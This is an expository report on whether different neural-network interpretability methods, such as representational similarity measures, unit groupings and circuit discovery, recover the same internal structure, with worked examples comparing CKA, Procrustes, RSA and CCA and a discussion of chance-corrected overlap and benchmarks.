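# Do Different Interpretability Methods Recover the Same Internal Structure of a Neural Network?

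## What counts as a map of a network, and when two maps agree

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training on examples, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps, so nobody knows in advance how the finished network works. Interpretability researchers try to find out by comparing patterns of activity, sorting the network's parts into groups, reading the trained numbers directly, or disabling a part and recording what changes. Each method produces a description of the network's interior, which this report calls a *map*, and two maps of the same network often look quite different. The question of whether they still show the same structure has several meanings, and answering it in one sense doesn't answer it in the others.

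### A small network

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, trained networks small enough to describe completely. Each network identifies the handwritten digit in a 28-by-28-pixel image. It consists of *units*, which each hold one number at a time, arranged in four layers: 784 input units (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 50 units each, and ten output units (one per digit). Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and each connection has a *weight*, a number that multiplies the value passing along it. A unit adds up the weighted values that reach it, typically applies a simple function such as turning negative sums into zero, and passes on the result, called its *activation*.

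The three sets of connections hold 39,200, 2,500 and 500 weights. These stay fixed once training ends, whereas the activations change with every image. If we show the network 1,000 images and record the activations of the 50 units in one hidden layer, we get a table of 1,000 rows and 50 columns. This table is the layer's *representation* of those images. It depends on the choice of images as much as on the network, although a paper may refer to "the representation" of a layer as though there were only one.

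### The kinds of map

Methods differ in what a researcher has to supply and in the form of what comes back.

| Kind of map | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | Two representations of the same inputs, from two layers or two networks | One number for how alike they are |
| Grouping of units | A profile of each unit: its activations, its weights or its effect on the output | A division of the units into groups |
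| Concept location | Activations, plus a label for each input (say, whether the digit contains a closed loop) | A unit or a direction that tracks the label |
| Dictionary of features | Activations without labels | A long list of directions, a few of which add up to the activations on any one input |
| Circuit | The network, inputs for one task and a score for the behaviour | A subset of parts and connections that, on the method's evidence, produces the behaviour |

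A *direction* here is a fixed weighted sum of units, such as 0.8 times unit 3 minus 0.5 times unit 17. Researchers usually build a dictionary of directions with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second model that learns to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few entries from a large list. Each entry is called a *latent* and has a direction and an activation. The list normally has more entries than there are units, because many researchers think that networks represent more features than they have units.

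Mapping a circuit requires intervening on the network. In *ablation*, a researcher removes a part, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average. In *activation patching*, the researcher replaces the activation with its value from another input. A circuit that reproduces the full network's behaviour on its own has high *faithfulness*. In language models, a circuit's parts, or nodes, are often larger than single units. Many are attention heads, which carry information from one word position to another. A connection, or edge, is then a route from one node's output to another's input rather than a single weight.

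These products support different conclusions. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) reviews them alongside their counterparts in neuroscience and discusses the limits of each. A probe (a small model that predicts a label from activations) shows that the information is present. But it may rely on something merely correlated with the label, or it may be powerful enough to perform a computation that the network never performs. Even a sound probe doesn't show whether the network uses that information. The paper gives the same warning about the geometry of representations, which suggests hypotheses about an algorithm but doesn't establish cause. Interventions provide better evidence of cause. Swapping in another activation can show that changing a part is sufficient to change the behaviour, but the same behaviour might still arise by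 other means.

### Three senses of connectivity

Several of these maps describe how the parts of a network relate to one another, and the word "connectivity" covers at least three such relations, whose names come from neuroscience. *Revealing directed effective connectivity of cortical neuronal networks from measurements* (2022) defines *structural* connectivity as the physical links between neural elements, *functional* connectivity as the statistical dependence between measurements of their activity, and *effective* connectivity as the causal influence of one element on another. In an artificial network, the weights give the structural connectivity exactly, which is rarely possible for a brain. Correlations between the columns of a representation give the functional connectivity. To find the effective connectivity, a researcher has to intervene on one unit and measure the change in another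 unit or in the output.

Despite its name, functional connectivity describes activations, and researchers can compute it without looking at the weights. A map that groups units by correlation is therefore *activation-based*. A *connectivity-based* map is one that researchers compute from weights or measured effects.

The three can differ greatly in the digit network. Two units in the same hidden layer are not connected, and ablating one does not change the other's activation. But if both receive similar weights from the same pixels, their activations rise and fall together, and their correlation may approach 1. *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* (2014) describes the same situation in the brain, where the responses of two regions can correlate perfectly because they share an input or because an intermediate region relays signals from one to the other. It also allows for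 the reverse, an excitatory link with no detectable correlation. An extreme case in an artificial network is a unit whose activation is zero on every test image, so that it has outgoing weights but transmits nothing through them on those images.

Maps also differ in whether they show direction. Correlation is symmetric, as *Bringing Anatomical Information into Neuronal Network Models* (2020) points out, whereas causes run one way. The same physical structure can also support different functional and effective connectivity, depending on the input and the state of the network. A map of correlations or effects therefore depends on the inputs used to make it, and only a map of the weights describes the network alone.

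The distinction also applies to the similarity of two units. They have *upstream similarity* if they respond to inputs in similar ways, and *downstream similarity* if they affect the output in similar ways. Two units with identical activations but opposite outgoing weights are similar upstream but not downstream, because they push the output in opposite directions.

*Revealing networks from dynamics* (2014) warns that studies use connectivity terms with different and overlapping meanings. It calls all non-structural connectivity "effective", whereas in *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity*, effective connectivity means the structural links plus a model of how each node behaves over time. It is therefore safer to state what was measured than to rely on these terms.

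A map made from weights alone can still hold a lot of information. Lässig compared the ten output units of a network, each with 50 incoming weights, by computing the cosine similarity of every pair. This measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of their size. The result is a ten-by-ten table. Lässig then scrambled the order of the units and searched all 3,628,800 possible orders for the one that best fitted a reference table, an average over five other networks whose order was known. Some of the networks were trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of the hidden units at each training step. For these, the search identified every digit correctly in all ten test networks. It was right 38% of the time for networks with ordinary training and 12% for untrained networks, where guessing would give 10%. The map was much easier to read in networks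 trained with dropout, even though the two kinds of trained network classified digits almost equally well.

### Four things "the same structure" can mean

He and colleagues illustrate levels of description with a cash register. Two registers may both add correctly while one works in decimal and the other in binary, and two that both work in decimal may be built from different hardware. We can say whether two registers are the same only after choosing a level of description. Researchers use at least four standards to judge whether two maps of a network agree.

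Two similarity measures can give the same ranking even if their scores differ. For example, under both measures, layer 2 may be more similar to layer 3 than to layer 1, or network A may be more similar to B than to C.

Two maps group units the same way when pairs of units that share a group on one map also share a group on the other. The Rand index measures this agreement as the fraction of pairs that both maps put together or both keep apart.

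Two methods can find *the same subspace* of a network's activations even when their lists of directions do not match entry by entry. A subspace is everything that can be reached by combining a given set of directions. North and east, for example, describe the same flat ground as north-east and north-west.

By a causal standard, two maps agree if they identify the same units, heads or connections as the ones whose removal or replacement changes the behaviour.

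Two maps can agree by one standard and disagree by another. Suppose we rotate a representation, replacing its 50 units with 50 mixtures of them while preserving every distance between images. Many similarity measures are unaffected by rotation by design (a change that doesn't affect a measure is one of its *invariances*), so every ranking stays the same. But the original groups of units are lost, because each new unit is a mixture of the old ones.

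Under the causal standard, agreement also depends on whether one compares nodes, which are the model's components, or edges, which are the paths along which information flows between them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports on pairs of circuits that one search procedure found for the same task in a language model. For indirect object identification, where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names, the paired circuits share 64% of their nodes but only 4% of their edges, so they would count as largely the same mechanism only if one compares nodes.

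### Scoring overlap, and what chance would give

Figures such as 64% and 4% are values of the *Jaccard index*, also known as intersection over union. For two selections A and B,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of items in both selections divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical selections and 0 for selections with nothing in common. Items that neither selection contains do not count, which suits circuits, since most connections lie outside any given circuit and a measure that rewarded joint absences would make almost all circuits look alike.

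The index is hard to interpret without knowing what value random selection would produce. If two people each pick 50 of the 500 weights between the digit network's last hidden layer and its output at random, they will on average share about 5 picks out of about 95 distinct weights, giving an index of about 0.05. If they each pick 250, still at random, they will share about 125 out of 375, and the index will be about 0.33.

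Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, proved the general rule while studying which species turn up on the same islands. If one selection includes each item with probability p₁ and the other, independently, with probability p₂, then an item falls in both with probability p₁p₂ and in at least one with probability p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. The expected index is the ratio of the two:

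E[J] = p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂).

Chung and colleagues recommend subtracting this value from the observed one, so that zero means no association. The paired circuits contain 67.7% and 73.0% of the nodes, and two random selections of those sizes would have an expected overlap of about 54%, so chance would account for most of the observed 64%. A modest overlap can also be far above chance. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for variants of one task have a mean overlap of between 0.30 and 0.66 on their top 5% of edges, while the formula gives about 0.026 for random selections of that size.

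Two small circuits can overlap far more than chance predicts and still share few edges. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) compared thousands of circuits for one task in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 32,491 edges by Mahale's count. The expected overlap between two random circuits of 200 edges is 0.3%. The observed mean was 14%, about 45 times higher, but the median pair shared only 4% of its edges. Mahale rightly puts little weight on the 45-fold difference.

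The formula also assumes that every item is equally likely to be selected, which is not true of real methods. If two methods both tend to select large weights or late layers, they will overlap more than the formula predicts, even if neither reveals anything about the behaviour in question. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a similar problem when they compared two models trained on the same proof-writing tasks. The ten top-scoring attention heads overlapped heavily between the models under a fixed selection rule, but the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu chose at random among heads with equal scores, so part of the agreement had come from the tie-breaking rule. For groups of connections, they used a random baseline weighted by score, and the observed overlap was sometimes close to it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery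 of LLMs* (2026) points out that a method can get a perfect consistency score by returning the same circuit for every task.

Comparisons of groupings also need to be corrected for chance agreement. Two random divisions of 50 units into ten groups of five will agree on whether two units belong together for about 85% of pairs, because most pairs are in different groups both times. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this expected agreement.

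### Why two maps may disagree

Low overlap that remains after the correction for chance has three possible explanations. The first is that the methods measure different things. A grouping by correlation and a grouping by effect on the output can both be accurate and have little in common, in which case there is no conflict to resolve. The second is that one of the methods is unreliable, so that its map changes with the sample of inputs or with the *seed*, the number that fixes the random starting point of a training run. Repeating the method shows how much its maps vary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) includes such a check for circuits extracted from inputs in different frequency bands. In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, which suggests specialisation, but the gap was only about 0.5 to 1.6 times the ordinary spread between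 repeated draws. The third is that several circuits each reproduce the behaviour faithfully. The explanation is then not *identifiable*, meaning that more than one circuit meets the method's own criteria. Better data will not resolve this kind of disagreement, and rerunning a method may not reveal it, since the method can return the same one of several valid circuits every time.

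## How representational similarity measures work

A similarity measure can compare two representations with different numbers of units, but each row must correspond to the same input in both. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts about 100 measures across 14 software packages, including at least 12 variants of a single measure. They differ mainly in their invariances, the changes to a representation that they ignore. A strict measure ignores little more than the order of the units, while a permissive one ignores any change that a linear map can undo.

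X and Y denote the two representations. Researchers usually begin by subtracting each unit's mean from its column, so that adding a constant to a unit doesn't change the result. Most of the formulas then use either XᵀY, which contains the inner product (multiply matching entries, then add) of every unit in X with every unit in Y, or XXᵀ, which contains the inner product of every pair of inputs within X. The size of a table A, written ‖A‖, is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

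### An example with four inputs

Suppose X has two units with these activations on four inputs:

u₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 and u₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2.

Y has the units 3u₁ and u₂, so the only difference is that one unit responds three times as strongly. If we plot each input as a point with its two activations as coordinates, the inputs form a square with sides of 1 in X and a rectangle measuring 3 by 1 in Y. Both u₁ and u₂ have length 1, and their inner product is 0. Writing diag(a, b) for a two-by-two table with a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, we get

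XᵀX = diag(1, 1), YᵀY = diag(9, 1), XᵀY = diag(3, 1),

with ‖X‖ = √2 and ‖Y‖ = √10. Every score below follows from these numbers.

### Matching single units

The strictest measure considered here pairs individual units. If both layers have the same number of units, it looks for the best one-to-one pairing. Soft matching, the subject of *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), extends this to layers of different widths by letting a unit divide its weight among several partners:

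d(X, Y) = min over P of Σ Pₖₗ ‖xₖ − yₗ‖².

Here xₖ and yₗ are single units (columns), and the entries of P are non-negative weights. Each row of P sums to 1 divided by the number of units in X, and each column to 1 divided by the number in Y. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) turns the result into a similarity score by averaging the correlation between each unit of Y and its match.

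In the example, pairing u₁ with 3u₁ and u₂ with itself gives an average squared distance of (4 + 0)/2 = 2, while the opposite pairing gives (2 + 10)/2 = 6. The measure uses the pairing with the smaller distance. Both correlations in that pairing are 1, so the score is 1. The measure is strict but still gives a perfect score here, because only the scale of a unit changed and correlation ignores scale.

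If we instead rotate the square by 45 degrees, the new units are (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₁ − u₂)/√2. The inputs keep the same arrangement, but each new unit correlates with each old one at only 0.71 in absolute value, so the soft matching score falls to 0.71. Soft matching is therefore suited to questions about what individual units respond to.

### Rotating one representation onto the other

Procrustes alignment allows any rotation or reflection R and chooses the one that minimises ‖Y − XR‖². If one layer has fewer units, researchers fill it out with columns of zeros. One common score is

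Procrustes similarity = nuc(XᵀY) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖),

where nuc, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a table's singular values. For a diagonal table without negative entries, these are simply the diagonal entries. The example gives (3 + 1)/(√2 × √10) = 4/4.47 = 0.89.

This score ignores rotation, reflection and uniform scaling. It cannot undo an arbitrary deformation (*How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, 2026). For example, comparing a square with the rectangle made by stretching it gives a score below 1.

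Papers report different numbers under the name "Procrustes". Cloos and colleagues convert the same quantity to an angle and rescale it, which would give 0.70 here. Wu and colleagues align the representations and then average the correlations of the aligned units, which would give 1, because the best rotation leaves the units where they are and the tripling does not affect correlation. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 measures, lists three with "Procrustes" in their names, one of which permits only reorderings of units.

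### Comparing the relations between inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares X and Y without aligning them. It computes a dissimilarity for every pair of inputs, separately in X and in Y, and then correlates the two lists. Researchers choose both the dissimilarity measure and the type of correlation, so RSA is a family of measures. The squared Euclidean distances for the six pairs in the example are as follows.

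| Pairs of inputs | Distance in X | Distance in Y | Rank in X | Rank in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | 1 | 9 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1–4 and 2–3 | 2 | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Pearson correlation uses the distances themselves. The products of their deviations from the mean sum to 6.67, and the squared deviations sum to 1.33 in X and 97.33 in Y, so the score is 6.67/√(1.33 × 97.33) = 0.59. Spearman correlation uses the ranks, with ties sharing their average rank, and gives 12/√(12 × 16) = 0.87. The Spearman score is high mainly because the diagonals are the longest distances in both shapes. The Pearson score is lower because it also depends on the sizes of the distances, and 9 is close to 10 and far from 1 in Y, whereas the corresponding distance in X equals the shortest one.

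With Euclidean distances, RSA is unaffected by rotation, reflection and overall scaling. The Spearman version is also unaffected by any distortion that preserves the order of the distances. Another common dissimilarity is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two inputs' activation patterns. With it, RSA is only approximately unaffected by rotation, because computing the correlation subtracts each pattern's mean over units, and a rotation can change that mean. Wu and colleagues use this dissimilarity but describe RSA as unaffected by rotation.

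Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares relations between inputs, but it uses inner products instead of distances:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, although it looks like a comparison of units, so CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables of relations between inputs. In the example it is (9 + 1)/(√2 × √82) = 10/12.81 = 0.78. Like Procrustes similarity, CKA ignores rotation, reflection and overall scale. Unlike Spearman RSA, it changes when a distortion preserves only the order of the distances, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows formally. Kernel versions of CKA replace the inner product with another similarity function, and some of these give most weight to close neighbours.

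CKA falls further than Procrustes similarity because it squares the singular values, which gives the largest directions of variation more influence. Cloos and colleagues calculated the effect of replacing one principal component (an independent direction of variation) with noise of the same variance. If the components have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, losing component k lowers CKA by about λₖ²/Σλᵢ² and the Procrustes score above by about λₖ/Σλᵢ. CKA therefore drops more than the Procrustes score when the lost component is large, and less when it is small. Recordings from five experiments on monkeys matched this prediction.

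The components of Y have variances in the ratio 9 to 1. Replacing u₂ with an unrelated pattern, u₃ = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2, gives one of the two units entirely different information, but CKA between the old and new versions of Y is still 81/82 ≈ 0.99. Procrustes similarity is 9/10 = 0.90.

CKA, RSA and Procrustes also share a limitation. They compare positions in activation space, not distances along a curved surface on which the inputs may lie. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, give the example of a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up. Rolling the sheet doesn't change any distance along it, yet the two shapes differ greatly under CKA and Procrustes. Their alternative compares how two networks stretch the surface around each input.

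### Allowing any linear map

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for another such pair, uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until it runs out of directions. The result is a list of canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. Some papers report their mean and others the mean of their squares:

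CCA(X, Y) = (1/N) Σ ρᵢ².

Any invertible linear change to X or Y leaves the list of correlations unchanged, because the weights can undo it. In the example, the weight 1/3 cancels the tripling, so both correlations and the score are 1. But CCA gives a direction with almost no variance as much influence as the direction with the most, so noise in low-variance directions can dominate the result.

Two variants are designed to correct this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the lowest-variance directions of each representation, typically keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then averages the canonical correlations between the directions that remain. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but replaces the plain average with Σ αᵢρᵢ, where the weights αᵢ sum to 1 and are meant to favour directions that account for more of X. Since the weights come from X alone,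 swapping the two representations can change the score.

Both variants give 1 in the example, but both still depend somewhat on scale. If Y contained 10u₁ instead of 3u₁, u₁ would account for 100/101 of its variance, just over 99%. SVCCA would then discard u₂ and still return 1, but based on only one direction.

Linear predictivity asks how well a linear map L can predict Y from X:

minimise ‖Y − XL‖².

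The score is usually the mean correlation between predicted and actual units, or R², the share of Y's variance that the prediction explains. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, an invertible linear change to X doesn't change the score, and in the example L = diag(3, 1) predicts Y perfectly, giving a score of 1. The score also depends on which representation predicts the other. If Y contained only u₁, X would still predict it perfectly, but Y would explain only half of the variance in X.

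The table adds the two variations on the example, one rotating X and the other replacing u₂ in Y. Soft matching and linear predictivity are mean correlations, and a unit that the map cannot predict at all counts as 0.

| Measure | X and Y (one unit tripled) | X and X rotated by 45° | Y and Y with u₂ replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft matching | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 1 | 0.90 |
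| RSA, Spearman | 0.87 | 1 | 0.50 |
| RSA, Pearson | 0.59 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Linear CKA | 0.78 | 1 | 0.99 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Linear predictivity | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

A measure that ignores more kinds of change can still give a lower score, as CCA does compared with CKA in the last column (0.50 against 0.99). CCA's score is lower because no linear map can recover the missing pattern, which CCA treats as half of the representation.

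Most of these measures also cannot distinguish a single unit with large activations from several identical units with smaller ones. Nine copies of u₁ contribute exactly as much to YYᵀ as the single unit 3u₁, so replacing 3u₁ with those copies would leave the Procrustes, RSA and CKA scores unchanged. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) use this kind of duplication to construct layers that compute the same function but have different RSA scores.

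### Which measures are tied to one another

RSA and CKA are more closely related than their scores of 0.59 and 0.78 suggest. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes both as comparisons of XXᵀ with YYᵀ. The squared distance between two inputs is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their inner product. If we subtract the row and column means from the table of squared distances and add back the overall mean, the squared lengths cancel and only −2XXᵀ remains. The cosine similarity of two tables centered this way is exactly linear CKA, or 0.78 in the example. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, credit Williams (2024) with this equivalence. It holds for squared Euclidean distances with the centering step. Ordinary RSA omits that step, so it can give a different score, as it does here.

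CKA and CCA also come from the same procedure with different penalties. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) fit the best linear readout of a target z, which has one value per input, from X and another from Y, then measure how well the two readouts agree on average over random targets. If the fit penalises large weights, the normalised average is CKA. If it penalises large outputs instead, the result is CCA's mean squared canonical correlation.

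In the example, a penalty on weights makes the readout from X proportional to (u₁·z)u₁ + (u₂·z)u₂ and the readout from Y proportional to 9(u₁·z)u₁ + (u₂·z)u₂. The tripled unit needs smaller weights to produce the same output, so the readout from Y relies on it more, and agreement falls to 0.78. With a penalty on outputs, the ninefold advantage disappears and the readouts are identical. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) gets a related result by adding a weight penalty to CCA. As the penalty on both sides grows without limit, the suitably normalised score approaches CKA. If the penalty grows on only one side, the score approaches the R² of linear regression.

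Procrustes similarity and CKA both equal 1 exactly when XXᵀ and YYᵀ are proportional, and linear predictivity is then 1 as well. For a fixed number of units, as CKA approaches 1, Procrustes similarity and the R² of linear predictivity must also approach 1. High linear predictivity does not guarantee high CKA. In the example, a linear map predicts Y perfectly, and a small ridge penalty would hardly change that, but CKA is only 0.78. Yamins and Nayebi prove a bound from ridge similarity to RSA under assumptions about the networks, but only for versions of RSA that first remove the effects of duplicated and rescaled units; ordinary RSA has no such bound.

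The CKA value needed to guarantee high Procrustes similarity depends on how the variance is spread. Suppose two representations share one pattern of variance 9, and each also has nine patterns of variance 1 that the other lacks. CKA is then 81/90 = 0.90, but Procrustes similarity is only 9/18 = 0.50. With enough small unshared patterns, CKA can be arbitrarily close to 1 while Procrustes similarity stays low, so no single CKA threshold works for representations of every size.

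Other evidence on Procrustes points the opposite way. Cloos and colleagues adjusted artificial data to reach chosen pairs of angular Procrustes and CKA scores against one monkey recording. They found that a high angular Procrustes score forced CKA to be high, but CKA could be high without a high angular Procrustes score. Harvey and colleagues proved that a small Procrustes distance implies a small average distance between readouts. A small average distance between readouts also implies a small Procrustes distance when the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², is low, meaning a few directions hold most of the variance.

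Despite these results, high Procrustes similarity doesn't guarantee high CKA either. Suppose X has 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance, and Y is the same except that one unit's activations are five times as large. Procrustes similarity is then 0.93, but CKA is only 0.46. This is compatible with the proof by Harvey and colleagues, which bounds the distance between readouts. CKA is a cosine, and two short readouts can be close together but point in quite different directions. A threshold for one measure therefore can't be converted into a threshold for the other without knowing how the variance is distributed.

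### Too few units or too few inputs

Even a well-chosen measure can be biased by the size of the sample. Kang and colleagues analysed what happens when researchers record only some of the units. They first break XXᵀ and YYᵀ into principal patterns over the inputs (their eigenvectors), with strengths λᵢ and μₐ. If Mᵢₐ is the squared inner product between pattern i of X and pattern a of Y, then

CKA = Σ λᵢ μₐ Mᵢₐ / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμₐ²).

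CCA adds up the same overlaps without weighting them by strength. In the four-input example, both representations have the patterns u₁ and u₂, so each pattern overlaps fully with its counterpart and not at all with the other.

When the sample of units is small, its principal patterns differ from those of the full population. A pattern remains identifiable only if its strength exceeds a threshold that depends on the ratio of inputs to recorded units. Weaker patterns mix with many others, which reduces their measured overlap with the other representation. Both CKA and CCA therefore underestimate the similarity that a full recording would show. In a simulation of two identical populations, where the true score was 1, samples of about 20 units gave much lower scores.

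The bias can also reverse the ranking of two models. Kang and colleagues simulated a "brain" and two models. The first model shared the brain's three strongest patterns, and the second shared the next three, but more closely. The second model had the higher CCA score when all units were included but the lower score with 30 sampled units and 200 inputs, because weaker patterns are lost first.

Their correction assumes that pattern strengths fall off as a power law, estimates the rate from the data, and uses it to infer the likely true overlaps from the measured ones. In the simulation of identical populations, it brought the estimate close to 1. It also raised the models' scores and changed how some of them ranked when applied to 20 of 103 neurons recorded from V2, a visual area of the monkey brain. But it can recover only the strongest patterns, and it does not correct for noise in the recordings.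 The problem is easier to avoid in artificial networks because researchers can usually record every unit.

Too few inputs tend to inflate scores. After centering, activations on four inputs can vary in only three independent ways. If X contained u₃ as well as u₁ and u₂, a linear map could predict any Y, even pure noise, and both linear predictivity and CCA would be 1. Testing the map on inputs not used to fit it reveals this problem, and Wu and colleagues do this for each of the measures they fit.

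CKA doesn't fit a map between representations, but it can still score unrelated representations as similar. When units far outnumber inputs, random activations place all the inputs at nearly equal distances from one another. Two unrelated random representations therefore have almost the same pairwise similarities between inputs, and their CKA approaches 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore distinguishes ordinary CKA from a version that uses an unbiased estimator, for which a value near zero indicates no more agreement than chance.

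*How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* gives a correction of this kind. For n inputs, with rᵢ and sᵢ as the rows of X and Y for input i, it replaces ‖XᵀY‖² with

H(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² − (n/(n − 2)) Σ ‖rᵢ‖²‖sᵢ‖² + ‖X‖²‖Y‖²/((n − 1)(n − 2))

and divides by √(H(X, X) H(Y, Y)). The subtraction removes the contribution of each input's comparison with itself, which is positive even when the representations have nothing in common. In the four-input example H(X, Y) is 10 − 10 + 3.33 = 3.33, and the corrected score is 3.33/√(0.67 × 48.67) = 0.59 instead of 0.78. It matches Pearson RSA here only because every input has the same total distance to the others. The paper does not claim that the corrected ratio is exactly unbiased, and it keeps negative values, which can arise when two representations are unrelated.

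Kang and colleagues found that the number of inputs had a subtler effect on the strongest patterns than the number of units did. This finding concerns how well a sample of units recovers the similarity on a fixed set of inputs, so it doesn't show that a score from a few inputs will hold for other inputs.

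## How far representational similarity measures agree with one another

To judge between similarity measures that ignore different changes to a representation, researchers need test cases where they already know, or can reasonably assume, which representations are alike. Which measure does best depends heavily on how they build those cases.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, applied two requirements from statistics to similarity measures. A measure should be sensitive, so that its score changes when a representation loses something important, and specific, so that it stays much the same when nothing important changes. They tested linear CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance, mainly on BERT, an early language model.

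The specificity test compared copies of BERT trained from different seeds, assuming that the same layer should be similar in every copy. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one copy was less similar to layer 7 of another than to any other layer of its own copy. Under CKA, the two layer 7s were more similar to each other than layer 7 was to layers 4 or 10 of the same copy. Procrustes gave the same result as CKA only when the layers being compared within a copy were four or five apart.

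To test sensitivity, researchers deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the damaged layer measured as less similar to the original than the same layer of a copy trained from a different random seed. With PWCCA, this happened after about 55% of the components were deleted, when the accuracy of a probe for the sentiment of film reviews had dropped from 80% to 75%. With Procrustes, it happened at about 85%, with the probe at 70%. With CKA, it happened only at 97%, with the probe at 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. This fits CKA's emphasis on the largest directions of variation.

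Ding and colleagues then correlated each measure's distances with differences in accuracy over thousands of representations. Procrustes was rarely best but usually close to it, whereas PWCCA did worse when layer depth varied and CKA did worse when components were deleted. However, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) includes a similar deletion test on image networks, in which Procrustes did worse than both for one layer of ResNet-18. The rank correlations for that layer were 0.84 for PWCCA, 0.66 for CKA and 0.51 for Procrustes, compared with 0.69, 0.56 and 0.68 in Ding and colleagues' test.

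Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, looked for changes that affect the CKA score but not the network's behaviour, and found that such changes are easy to make in many cases. According to a survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), the researchers could even modify several layers to reach CKA scores of their choosing while hardly changing the network's function.

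The earlier example of 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance shows how this is possible. If we multiply one unit's activation by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weights by 1,000, the network's output stays the same, but CKA between the old and new layers falls to about 0.10. Procrustes similarity falls almost as far, to 0.11, while CCA stays at 1.

### A benchmark of 24 measures

These early tests covered only a few measures. The ReSi benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues covers 24, along with 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Its six tests establish the right answer in two ways.

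Two of the tests rely on the models' predictions. For each dataset, Klabunde and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random seed. In the first test, a good measure should rate two models as less similar the more their accuracies differ. In the second, it should do so the more their predictions on individual inputs differ.

The other four tests rely on how the researchers made the representations. Three use groups of models, usually five to a group, and require models from the same group to be more similar than models from different groups. The groups differ in the share of training labels that are random, in how reliably an artificial cue in the input gives away the label, or in how heavily the researchers altered the training inputs to make the model robust. The last test uses the layers of a single network, where similarity should fall as the distance between layers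 grows.

No measure was best throughout. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images, which researchers seldom use, scores how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both representations. Procrustes was consistently in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out. Even within one test, results varied by architecture. PWCCA ordered the layers of BERT and of a graph network almost perfectly, with correlations of 1.00, but its correlation on ResNet-18 was only 0.11.

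The 24 measures are also not independent of one another. Orthogonal Procrustes and its angular version have identical scores in all 18 of the example results that Klabunde and colleagues print, because one is a rescaling of the other and these tests depend only on order. Yet two Procrustes variants can give very different results even when they differ only in whether they first scale each representation to the same overall size. On BERT models trained with different shares of random labels, the variant with scaling scored 0.49 and the one without it scored 0.86, where 1 means perfect separation of the groups. On a graph dataset, the correlation with differences in the models' outputs was 0.63 with scaling and −0.18 without it.

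The answers ReSi treats as correct also depend on assumptions. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the groups of models behaved as intended, but acknowledge that models that behave identically can work differently inside. Except in its layer test, the benchmark uses only the last hidden layer.

### Telling families of vision models apart

Wu and colleagues used a different standard, namely whether a measure can tell which models have the same architecture and type of training. They took 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, so that differences in training data could not affect the result. The models form six families:

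- 14 convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, trained with labels
- 4 transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them, trained with labels
- 4 ConvNeXt models, which are convolutional but borrow from transformer design
- 4 Swin models, which are transformers with some convolutional properties
- 4 convolutional networks trained without labels (*self-supervised*)
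- 5 self-supervised transformers

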